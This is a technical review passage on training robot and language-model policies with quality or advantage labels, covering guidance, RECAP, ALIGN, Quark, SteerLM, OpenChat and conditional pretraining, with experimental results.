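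Guidance also helps with rare actions. In the earlier example, ordinary conditioning raises the probability of the one-in-a-thousand action only to 0.0028, while guidance with a power of 10 raises it to 0.96. But guidance amplifies the network's errors. If the network overestimates an action's ratio by 10%, a power of 10 makes that action's weight 2.6 times too large.

Frans and colleagues prove that the guided policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for any power w ≥ 0, provided that P(good | s, a) never falls as the advantage rises. The proof assumes exact advantages and sampling. If P(good | s, a) is proportional to exp(A), the guided policy is the one that advantage-weighted regression with temperature 1/w is trained to match. Weighted regression requires choosing the temperature before training, whereas guidance allows many values of w to be tested on one trained network.

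The calculation is simple for diffusion and flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. At each step, the network predicts a direction v in which to move. Taking the logarithm of the formula turns the ratio into a difference, so the program moves in the direction

v(no label) + w · [v(good) − v(no label)]

One network can make both predictions if training sometimes hides the label, which CFGRL does 10% of the time.

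In tests with a learned value function, Frans and colleagues labelled an action 1 (good) if its advantage was at least zero, and 0 (bad) otherwise. In theory, the power should then have no effect, because 0 and 1 don't change when raised to a positive power. Higher powers still helped in practice, perhaps because a trained network blurs the boundary between good and bad actions. On eight simulated robot-arm tasks, CFGRL matched or beat both weighted regression with a diffusion policy and another value-based method. It was best or joint best on five of nine other tasks, which were mostly mazes and object manipulation.

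Guidance can also work without a value function when the label is a goal, by comparing the model's behaviour given that goal with its behaviour given no goal. With the power fixed at 3, this raised the success rate of goal-conditioned cloning on 17 of 24 simulated tasks and lowered it on three. In one giant maze, success rose from 4% to 30%.

### RECAP and π\*0.6

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has used advantage labels to train real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method, RECAP, and the model it produced. π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for the robot. The company pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. RECAP then improves it on one task at a time:

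1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A human operator watches some attempts and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
2. A value function learns from all the data collected so far for the task. Each step earns −1 and a failure earns a large penalty, so the value of a state on a successful run is minus the number of steps left. The network divides the possible values into 201 bins and predicts a probability for each. The average over the bins is V.
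3. The program estimates the advantage of each recorded action over the next 50 steps and compares it with a threshold for the task. The model's input then includes the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the model learns to predict the recorded action.
4. The robot attempts the task again with the positive label, and the process repeats.

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 300 more steps to finish the task, and 50 steps later it predicts 220 more. The estimated advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = +30, because the robot did in 50 steps what usually takes 80. If the robot fumbles during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 330, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 300 = −80. A slow but successful episode can therefore contain both positive and negative examples.

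The operator's corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function estimates, on the assumption that the operator always acts well. Corrections help with large mistakes, but Amin and colleagues note that they do little for details such as speed, which the robot has to improve through its own attempts. Each round retrains both networks from their pretrained versions, because continuing from the previous round's networks could make them drift gradually.

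RECAP controls the strength of the improvement mainly through the threshold. In the three-action example, the advantages are −0.16, +0.14 and +0.54. A threshold of zero keeps the second and third actions and gives a success rate of 0.60, while a threshold of 0.2 keeps only the third and gives 0.90. During fine-tuning, about 40% of the individual actions in the robot's attempts usually get the positive label. The figure was about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations produced reliable but slow behaviour.

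Amin and colleagues found this easier than relying on guidance. High guidance powers pushed the robot's movements to the edge of what it had learned and could make them too aggressive. The researchers hide the label in 30% of training examples, so guidance remains available, and they sometimes use powers between 1.5 and 2.5.

They compared the final model with π\*0.6 after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

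| Task | Throughput | Success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Up about 50% over two rounds | Success above 90% after one round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | More than doubled | Failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
| Box assembly | Doubled over two rounds, after a drop in the first | Success about 90% for folding and for labelling the box |

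Training needed little data by the standards of reinforcement learning. Folding T-shirts and shorts used 300 attempts per round, with no corrections. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections per round.

In another test, the robot had to fold one shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often made the earlier model fail. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes collected for the experiment.

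### Comparisons with other methods

For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also trained one model with advantage-weighted regression and another with a version of PPO, using the same data as their final model. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the model trained on demonstrations. The model trained with weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but was slow at the task. PPO needed a very tight limit on how much the policy could change.

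The comparison favours RECAP in some respects. PPO is designed for fresh data but had to learn from a fixed collection, and both alternatives started from a model that had not seen advantage labels in pretraining. Still, collecting fresh data on real robots is slow, and policy gradients require the probability of an action, which is hard to compute with flow-matching models.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid policy gradients for the same reason, but they filter attempts instead of labelling them. They clone only successful attempts, both real and generated by a learned video model of the robot's surroundings. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Neither they nor Amin and colleagues compare RECAP with filtering, so their results don't show whether the negative examples are useful.

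Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OVOGO*, provide such a comparison. They trained several methods on the same fixed data from three sets of simulated tasks, and ran 20 trials of each on a real robot that stacked blocks. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Method | RoboTwin | DexJoCo | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60.7 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 45 |
| Cloning successes | 54.1 | 27.6 | 75.1 | 55 |
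| RECAP | 64.2 | 29.0 | 76.1 | 65 |
| OVOGO | 68.2 | 36.9 | 78.4 | 80 |

RECAP clearly beat cloning successes on RoboTwin, but the other margins are small given the number of trials or the variation between training runs. RECAP also updated the whole model, while cloning successes updated only the part that produces actions.

RECAP labels only recorded actions. To get past this limit, OVOGO samples new actions from the current policy, scores them with a learned value function and makes the better ones more likely. This brings back the problem of judging actions whose results nobody has seen. OVOGO therefore fits the values to recorded returns and separately trains the network to rank recorded actions above altered ones. When the network was trained on the ranking alone, success on LIBERO fell to 53.3%, well below the starting policy's rate.

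### Wrong labels and ignored labels

Advantage conditioning can fail because the labels are wrong or because the model ignores them. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two problems separately.

Condition fidelity, their measure of label accuracy, compares the labels with human judgements of each video frame. It combines precision (the share of positive labels that are correct) with recall (the share of good frames that get a positive label).

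Their other measure, vector-field separability, tests whether the label affects the policy. The researchers hold the observation and the random noise fixed, switch the label, and record how the predicted movement changes. They repeat this for many observations and calculate

B / (B + W)

where B is the variation between the average effects of the labels and W is the variation in each label's effect across observations. A score near 1 means that switching the label has a consistent effect. A score near 0 can mean that the model ignores the label, but also that the effect depends on the situation. A policy for which "good" means moving left in one place and right in another could score badly while using its label correctly.

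ALIGN changes both how labels are produced and how they enter the model. It replaces the value function with a classifier that compares two frames and predicts whether the later one shows clear progress. The classifier learns from ordinary demonstrations, in which later frames are usually further along in the task, so the label measures progress rather than a true advantage. RECAP puts the label in the text input, so it has to pass through the language model before it reaches the network that produces movements. To strengthen the label's effect, ALIGN feeds it into every layer of that network, where it scales and shifts the activations.

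Wang and colleagues tested the method on stacking bowls and hanging up a key, with 30 trials per policy on each task. The training data were 100 clean demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and recoveries, all of which ended in success.

| Method | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning clean demonstrations | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Cloning all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels in the style of π\*0.6 | 50.0% | 26.7% |
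| Labels from χ₀, another earlier method | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| ALIGN's labels, given as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Full ALIGN | 90.0% | 56.7% |

For the bowls, the gap between ALIGN and χ₀ is unlikely to be due to chance, with 95% intervals of 74–97% and 39–73%. For the key, the intervals overlap, at 39–73% and 19–51%. Wang and colleagues also caution that the results do not show that the better labels and the new way of feeding them in each help separately.

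This is also not a full test of RECAP. The baseline had no operator corrections or repeated rounds, and it labelled the top 70% of actions positive. Amin and colleagues report about 30% for pretraining in their appendix, but their main text puts the threshold at the 30th percentile, which could mean that either 30% or 70% of actions are labelled positive. Labelling only 70% positive limits recall when nearly all frames are good, so the lower accuracy of the baseline's labels may partly reflect this choice.

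A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that a model can ignore text. One policy was trained on three tasks, with only a written instruction to tell them apart. Its success rates on the three tasks were 0%, 26.7% and 0%. Also feeding the task's identity into the movement network raised them to 73.3%, 80.0% and 50.0%.

Wang and colleagues compared ALIGN with filtering on a third robot, which had to open a wardrobe door. Cloning all the demonstrations succeeded in 34% of 50 trials. Deleting the frames that ALIGN's classifier labelled negative, only 5.7% of the data, raised this to 76%. ALIGN, which keeps those frames with their negative label, reached 86%. Most of the improvement came from no longer imitating a small number of bad moments, and ALIGN's five additional successes could be due to chance. When it succeeded, ALIGN was also faster, averaging 43 seconds against 51 for filtering.

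## Fine-tuning language models on quality labels

Language models can learn from quality labels in the same way as robots, except that the labels rate written responses instead of deliveries. This avoids some of the problems described in the earlier sections, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text.

### Text as a sequence of actions

In Russo's mapping of reinforcement learning onto language models, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or parts of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. A trajectory is a prompt with its full response, and the return is a score for the finished response, such as a human rating or a check of the answer. The behaviour policy is whatever wrote the recorded responses, often the base model.

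Appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the transitions are deterministic. If the score depends only on the text, the outcome of a given response is deterministic too. Exact conditioning on success then produces only successful responses, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Even on a prompt that the base model answers well 1% of the time, it would succeed every time. In the earlier three-action example, success conditioning reached only 50% because even the best action could fail.

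Russo's bound on the error of a trained network, Proposition 6.1, is also at its tightest here:

|ρ(π̂) − ρ(π₊)| ≤ √(MΔ/2)

Here π̂ is the trained model, and Δ is its excess loss, summed over the tokens of a successful response. When a task involves luck, the successful runs include lucky events that the conditioned policy π₊ cannot bring about, which raises the mismatch M. In text generation, the states in successful runs match those that π₊ reaches, so M equals 1.

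For a single prompt, the proof follows from Pinsker's inequality. Summed over the tokens, Δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of whole responses under π₊ and under the trained model. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities these distributions give to any event, including success, differ by at most √(Δ/2).

The bound is weaker for long responses, because Δ grows with length. In a response of 200 tokens, an average excess loss of 0.0001 per token gives Δ = 0.02 and an error of at most 10 percentage points. An average of 0.01 per token gives Δ = 2 and raises the bound to 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. In Chaudhry's counting experiment, after supervised learning on correct answers, the accuracy of sampled answers was still far below the 100% that exact conditioning would give. To imitate only correct answers, a network has to compute which answer is correct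 before writing it.

M can also exceed 1 when the data mix many prompts, because easy prompts supply most of the successes. Suppose the average success rate is 50%, but responses to one hard prompt succeed only 5% of the time. That prompt's share of the successes is a tenth of its share of the prompts in use, so M rises to 10. Keeping the same number of successes for every prompt brings M back to 1.

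### Where chance returns

Chance again affects the label when it covers more than the model's own text. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply, which the model doesn't control. If the label records whether a whole support conversation solved the problem, some poor advice will get a good label because it happened to reach a knowledgeable customer. The results of tool calls, such as web searches, also introduce chance.

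Raters disagree, which adds another source of randomness. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and 90% of raters approve of one but only 30% approve of the other. If one random rater labels each answer, conditioning on approval selects the better answer 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of the time. More data of the same kind would not raise this figure. A *reward model*, a network trained to predict human ratings, gives the same text the same score every time. If it scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.3, conditioning on a score of 0.9 selects the better one every time. However, any mistake the reward model makes is repeated throughout the data.

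In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) tested a value-based method, ILQL, on tasks with both kinds of chance. ILQL adapts implicit Q-learning to tokens. It trains one model to imitate the recorded text and a second to estimate Q and V for each token. At run time, it multiplies the first model's probability for each token by exp(w · (Q − V)), where w sets the strength of the adjustment, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Advantage-weighted regression is based on the same formula, but ILQL applies it without training a separate policy. Because the first model gives a little probability to absurd tokens, ILQL also uses the penalty from conservative Q-learning.

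In one task, the model asked questions about a hidden image. It lost a point for every turn until the answers identified the image, and two more whenever the other speaker replied "yes" or "no". The recorded dialogues were full of yes-or-no questions, so plain imitation did badly. With the best settings for each method, the results were:

| Method | Average reward | Variation across settings |
|---|---|---|
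| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| Values of the recorded behaviour only | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| Decision Transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| Conservative Q-learning, per token | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Filtered cloning | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| Plain cloning | −10.85 | not reported |

Return conditioning did better than filtering but worse than ILQL. When the reward had no penalty for yes-or-no answers, the recorded dialogues were close to the best possible, and ILQL, filtering and plain cloning scored about the same.

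Snell and colleagues illustrate the need for planning with film reviews. Most sentences that begin "The movie was" are favourable and most that begin "The movie wasn't" are not, but the very best sentences also begin "The movie wasn't". A method that estimates only each token's average result chooses "was". They group return conditioning with such methods, but a model conditioned on the top score would choose "wasn't" here, because only the very best sentences have that score. Return conditioning has trouble when no recorded text earned the top score, or when the score depended on someone else's reply.

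ILQL needs three transformers during training and two at run time, and its training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Conditioning needs only one model and some extra text in its input.

### Control codes and reward tokens

The idea of putting such text in the input came from work on controlling style. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text, and began every sequence with a *control code* for its source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. Web addresses also served as codes. Given the same made-up news headline about a US president, the model wrote about Bush, Obama or Trump depending on the year in the address. The next section covers labels during pretraining.

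Amazon reviews carried an additional code for the reviewer's rating. The model praised a hair product when asked for a rating of 5.0 and complained about a flimsy phone case when asked for 1.0. The rating describes the quality of the product rather than the quality of the writing, so a five-star review is more favourable than a one-star review but not necessarily better written.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, turned control codes into rewards. Their method repeats three steps:

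1. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, and a reward function scores them. The responses join a growing pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal groups, usually five. Each group has its own reward token.
3. The model trains on all the groups, with the matching token in front of each prompt. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps its next-token probabilities close to those of the original model.

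The model always receives the top group's token, both when it generates the next round of responses and when the final version is in use. Because the groups are relative, "top fifth" refers to better text as the pool improves, and nobody has to choose a numerical target. This avoids the problem return-conditioned robots had with targets that were too high.

Lu and colleagues applied Quark to GPT-2, using Google's Perspective toxicity classifier as the reward function. For each test prompt, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so text with lower perplexity is usually more fluent.

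| Model | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with any toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| DExperts, an earlier method | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark also used fewer parameters than PPO and trained faster. Human judges, however, found no difference in toxicity between the two on these prompts, rating each less toxic in 12% of comparisons. They rated Quark more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO more fluent in 18%. In a test of sentiment, 95% of Quark's continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 94% for PPO, 62% for CTRL and 50% for GPT-2.

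Quark was less effective at reducing repetitive text. Human raters gave it 2.77 for overall quality, compared with 3.00 for a training loss that directly penalises repeated tokens. Combining the two raised the rating to 3.87.

By removing parts of the method, Lu and colleagues also tested how much the tokens and the fresh data contribute:

| Source of new responses | Groups used in training | Average highest toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity of three-word sequences |
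|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | All | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| Current model, top token | Top only | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.66 |
| Current model, no token | Top only | 0.263 | 14.2 | 0.77 |

The second row is close to offline conditioning, since all the responses come from the original model. It achieves much of the reduction in toxicity, and fresh responses provide the rest. The third row is repeated filtering, which reduced toxicity further but made the text clearly less fluent and varied. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the top group. The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A token that appears in every example carries no information, so the two procedures should be nearly the same, yet the resulting toxicity differs by more than a factor of two.

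### Scores from a reward model

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared conditioning with filtering, weighted regression and PPO on general questions to an assistant. They trained a reward model on human preferences, used it to score about 100,000 existing responses, and rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For conditioning, they placed a marker and the score, to one decimal place, before each response. At run time, they always set the score to 5.0, although most of the training responses scored between −2.5 and 2.5.

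The quality label strongly affected the model's responses. When asked how to manage time better, the model gave a list of useful steps with a label of 5.0, replied with a question at 0.0, and wrote an instruction to produce computer code at −5.0. The training set included the rejected answers from preference data, so the model had seen many poor responses.

All the models had eight billion parameters. GPT-4 rated their answers to 160 prompts out of 10:

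| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | not counted |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditioning | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditioning matched PPO with about 9% of the computing time. Human evaluators also ranked the two roughly level, ahead of the other three. Hu and colleagues note that they had not fully optimised their PPO system for speed, so the saving might be smaller against a faster one. The evaluators judged only richness, clarity and tone, not whether the answers were true.

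The comparison disadvantages weighted regression because it uses a temperature of 5. At that temperature, a response that scored 2.5 counts only e ≈ 2.7 times as much as one that scored −2.5. The model therefore cloned good and bad answers almost equally, which probably explains why it ended up worse than the starting model. A lower temperature might have helped, though sharp weights can also cause problems. When Snell and colleagues used advantage weights to train a policy from ILQL's values, the policy's best score was close to ILQL's, but its results varied about six times as much across settings.

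The filter was also mild. It kept every response that scored above average, so the model still imitated many mediocre answers, while conditioning on 5.0 targets a more extreme score. The result shows that conditioning worked well with little tuning, but not that it would beat the best possible filter.

### Using the author as the label

A label can help even if nobody has judged the individual responses. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. GPT-4 wrote the replies in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The only label is which model wrote the replies, marked by "GPT4" or "GPT3" at the start of each speaker's name. At run time, the user's question is always put in the GPT-4 format.

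Their method, C-RLFT, also applies the exponential weights of reward-weighted regression, with a higher reward for GPT-4 text. But the reward depends only on the label, so all responses with the same label get the same weight, which cancels when their probabilities are normalised. In theory, the solution is therefore the same as that of plain conditional cloning. The weights matter in practice because one network of limited capacity has to fit both kinds of text. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 conversations a weight of 1 and GPT-3.5 conversations a weight of 0.1, so that the two groups had about equal total weight.

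They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and measured how often its answers beat those of a reference model, with AI models as judges. These are average win rates on three benchmarks:

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 77.3% |
| Labels only | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| Weights only | 60.5% |
| All conversations, no labels or weights | 52.7% |
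| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8% |

Adding labels to the full set raised the win rate by 21 points, and even without weights the labelled model beat filtering by almost ten points. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the 64,000 weaker conversations that it could not learn from the 6,000 strong ones. The reweighting formula does not rule out this benefit of a shared network, which was hard to find in the locomotion tasks. Good data were scarcer here, and GPT-3.5's replies were still much better than the base model's own text.

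Using the GPT-3.5 format at run time made the answers much worse, which confirms that the model had learned the difference. The difference may include more than quality, because people with access to GPT-4 may have asked different questions. A GPT-4 judge might also favour text that resembles its own, so Wang and colleagues also ran tests with two other judges. The model outscored GPT-3.5 itself on all three benchmarks, but these scores date from 2023.

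### Rating several qualities at once

A single score cannot distinguish a response that is helpful but rude from one that is polite but useless. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, therefore used several labels, such as quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. NVIDIA, where they worked, describes the training in four steps:

1. People rate responses for each attribute, and a model learns to predict their ratings.
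2. This attribute model labels a larger and more varied collection of conversations.
3. The language model learns to predict each response from its prompt and its list of ratings.
4. Optionally, the language model writes new responses, the attribute model rates them, and the language model trains on the result.

The user sets the ratings at run time, so an application for children and a comedy writer can use the same model with different levels of humour. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to Llama 2 models, using nine attributes rated from 0 to 4, and set creativity, humour and toxicity to 0 at run time.

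On the Vicuna benchmark, NVIDIA reported scores of 655.75 for a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model, 646.25 for Guanaco 65B and 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with RLHF. These models differ in size, base model and data, so the gap is weak evidence about the training method. The SteerLM model based on Llama 2 70B scored 7.54 on MT-Bench in November 2023, which NVIDIA described as the highest score among commercially usable models trained on open data.

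Unlike Quark, SteerLM has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM, and the model drifted so far that its text had a very high perplexity. The reimplementation used different labels and data, so the original may not have had the same problem.

A more basic weakness is that nothing in the training checks whether the model's responses have the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduced SteerLM 2.0 to correct this. It uses the attribute model a second time, in the reweighting formula, with an ordinary fine-tuned model as the behaviour policy:

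P(y | a, x) ∝ P(y | x) · P(a | x, y)

Here a is the requested list of ratings, and P(a | x, y) is the attribute model's probability that response y to prompt x deserves them. The original SteerLM model generates several responses to each prompt, and the new model trains to match their target probabilities. If two responses are equally likely under both language models, but the attribute model gives the first a probability of 0.8 of deserving the requested ratings and the second 0.2, the new model should generate the first four times as often.

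Plain conditional cloning would reach the corresponding target for its own data if the network learned perfectly. SteerLM 2.0 corrects the learning error by testing the model's own responses, which requires more sampling and makes the method more like reinforcement learning.

### Conflicting objectives

With several labels, the user also has to know which combinations to request. The most helpful answer may not be the most harmless one. A model is on the *Pareto front* if no other available model does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Tracing this front with ordinary RLHF requires training a separate model for each balance of the objectives.

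*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model for different user preferences, with scores from several reward models included in its prompt. The user supplies preference weights that add up to one, and a formula converts them into requested scores. A simple proportional conversion can request a mediocre response even when a better one is possible. For example, if scores run from −2 to 2 and the user weights two objectives equally, it requests 0 for both.

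Their preferred formula sets the target score to the maximum for every objective whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of objectives. For the others, the target is a fraction N × weight of the way from the minimum score to the maximum. With two objectives scored from −2 to 2, equal weights now give targets of 2 and 2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 2 for the first objective and −2 + (2 × 0.2) × 4 = −0.4 for the second, while the proportional version would give only 1.2 and −1.2.

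Existing responses with high scores on every objective are rare, so return coverage is again the problem. Yang and colleagues address it by generating more such responses. They ask the model for the maximum score on all objectives but one and a random score on the last, then score its responses with the reward models. They discard a response only if it falls below a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on every objective. Training then continues on the remaining responses and the best of the original data. On assistant and summarisation tasks, the method achieved a better Pareto front than multi-objective RLHF, using about 10% of the GPU hours.

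Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, also trained a single model to balance objectives in many different ways, but they optimised the rewards instead of cloning labelled text. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the preference weights change the model's attention layers and don't appear in the prompt. This connects the weights to the model more strongly than a prompt would, and resembles ALIGN's solution for robots that ignored text labels. Wang and colleagues' method outperformed earlier multi-objective methods on two summarisation datasets.

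### Use in 2025 and 2026

Filtering has become more common than quality labels in mainstream fine-tuning. Russo describes rejection sampling followed by supervised learning as a core part of current training pipelines and cites DeepSeek-R1 as a large system that uses it. This shift probably happened because developers can now generate as many responses as they need. OpenChat's labels helped most because its supply of good data was small and fixed. A developer who can sample a hundred answers and keep the best has less need to train on the rest.

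NVIDIA still documented SteerLM 2.0 in the 25.02 release of its NeMo training software. In late 2026, *Steerable by Design* used SteerLM's label format as a baseline, fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about 361,000 conversations that each began with a list of attributes and their levels.

Later research on adjustable models has mostly followed Conditional Language Policy. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* adapts that method's mechanism to let users choose how cautious a model should be about bad outcomes. *One Model for All* (2026) aims for a single controllable model for several objectives, and *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) combines steering with GRPO-style training. In these designs, users still choose between legitimate preferences through the condition, while reinforcement learning is increasingly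 used to make the responses good.

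## Quality labels in pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. This is plain behaviour cloning, so the model learns to imitate text of every quality, including insults, private addresses and buggy code. Developers usually try to correct this afterwards through fine-tuning.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) argues for using quality labels from the start of training rather than relying on fine-tuning to correct the model afterwards. Large models tend to retain their training data through fine-tuning, and larger ones retain more, so bad behaviour may survive. Removing bad text before training avoids this but also removes whatever else the text could teach. As evidence that such filtering damages a model's abilities, the paper cites *Challenges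 in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), which trained models on versions of a web corpus filtered for toxicity. Labels should let a model learn from bad text without imitating it, just as they let a warehouse robot learn from slow deliveries.

### "Good" and "bad" tokens

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They set three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

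- *Toxicity*: a classifier estimated how offensive each sentence was in 1.95 million documents.
- *Personal data*: a detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details in each sentence.
- *Python style*: a checker counted violations of PEP8, Python's official style guide, in each line of 1.5 million code files.

Conditional training puts a "good" token before every sentence or line that passes a quality threshold and a "bad" token before the others. The model trains on the whole sequence. At run time, the program begins the text with the "good" token and prevents the model from producing the "bad" one.

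Labelling each sentence worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. If a forum thread contains nine polite sentences and one insult, any single label is wrong about part of it, and a document filter either keeps the insult or discards the polite sentences. Sentence labels also let the model learn what polite text looks like directly after an insult, which may help when a user's prompt is offensive.

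Korbak and colleagues compare the method to Decision Transformer, but their "good" token describes only the next sentence, while a return-to-go covers the rest of a run. The token more closely resembles the positive and negative labels that RECAP gives to short stretches of a robot's behaviour.

They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the scores. Filtering removed documents with a low average score and repeated the rest to keep the number of training tokens the same. Unlikelihood training used the normal loss on good segments. On each token of a bad segment, it used the loss −log(1 − π), where π is the token's probability, which trains the model to lower π. The other two methods were reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression.

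Text generated without a prompt had an average toxicity of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. As a rough measure of general ability, the researchers also compared each model's predictions with those of GPT-3, treating greater divergence as a loss of ability. No other use of the scores beat conditional training on both measures in any of the three tasks. Filtering produced cleaner Python, but it lost more ability than any other method on the Python and personal data tasks.

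The weighted regressions reduced toxicity only slightly. For reward-weighted regression, the chosen temperature was 1 and rewards ran from −1 to 0. The most toxic sentence possible therefore still had e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the weight of a harmless one, and the model was still trained to imitate it.

Fine-tuning each model on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark gave another measure of ability. These are the average scores:

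| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training barely lowered these scores, but filtering did almost as well, so the scores alone are weak evidence that filtering destroys useful knowledge. On HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, conditional training scored below ordinary pretraining, while filtering and both regressions matched or beat conditional training. When each model had 100 attempts per problem, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining.

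### Hostile prompts and labels added later

Korbak and colleagues also tested the models on adversarial prompts. They used InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to write prompts intended to make the models produce bad text. Over ten rounds, they gave it the most successful prompts so far as examples for writing new ones.

Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust to attack. On toxicity and personal data, conditionally trained models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than ordinary models'. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. Every method's scores were still rising after ten rounds, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done better.

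Some individual cases were also worse than the averages suggest. The worst prompt found against the conditional model on personal data, a list of email addresses, scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the worst prompt against the ordinary model. A "good" token at the start evidently did not stop the model from continuing an obvious pattern.

The researchers tested whether the labels had to be present from the start by taking ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and using conditional training for the rest. On personal data, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. It also took ten rounds of attack for the fully labelled model to reach the score that a model labelled late had after one round.

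This experiment changes the amount of labelled text as well as its timing, since the last model saw a tenth as many labels. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. Adding the two new tokens to a trained model also made it worse for about 100 million tokens of a 330-million-token run. Korbak and colleagues left out their reinforcement learning experiments because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not cover well-tuned RLHF.

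### Labelling part of the data

A model trained only on labelled text may do worse when the label is missing. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's match with GPT-3 and barely affected alignment.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) labelled only part of their pretraining data for toxicity. They split documents into pieces of 2,000 tokens and trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on up to 150 million samples. Only 4.14% of the pieces were toxic by their threshold. One version of the method put a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" before a piece, and the other used a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." The second version labelled 90% of the clearly toxic pieces and 90% of the clearly harmless ones. It left 65% of the data unchanged because many pieces fell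 between the thresholds for toxic and harmless.

Toxicity was measured as the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. With the non-toxic sentence added to the prompt, this chance was 61% lower than for an ordinary model, compared with 17% lower after filtering. Adding the sentence accounted for 54 of the 61 percentage points, so the labels gave the user a way to ask for harmless text but hardly changed what the model wrote by default. Average accuracy on five standard language tasks did not fall. Labelling each piece reduced toxicity by 11% more than labelling whole documents.

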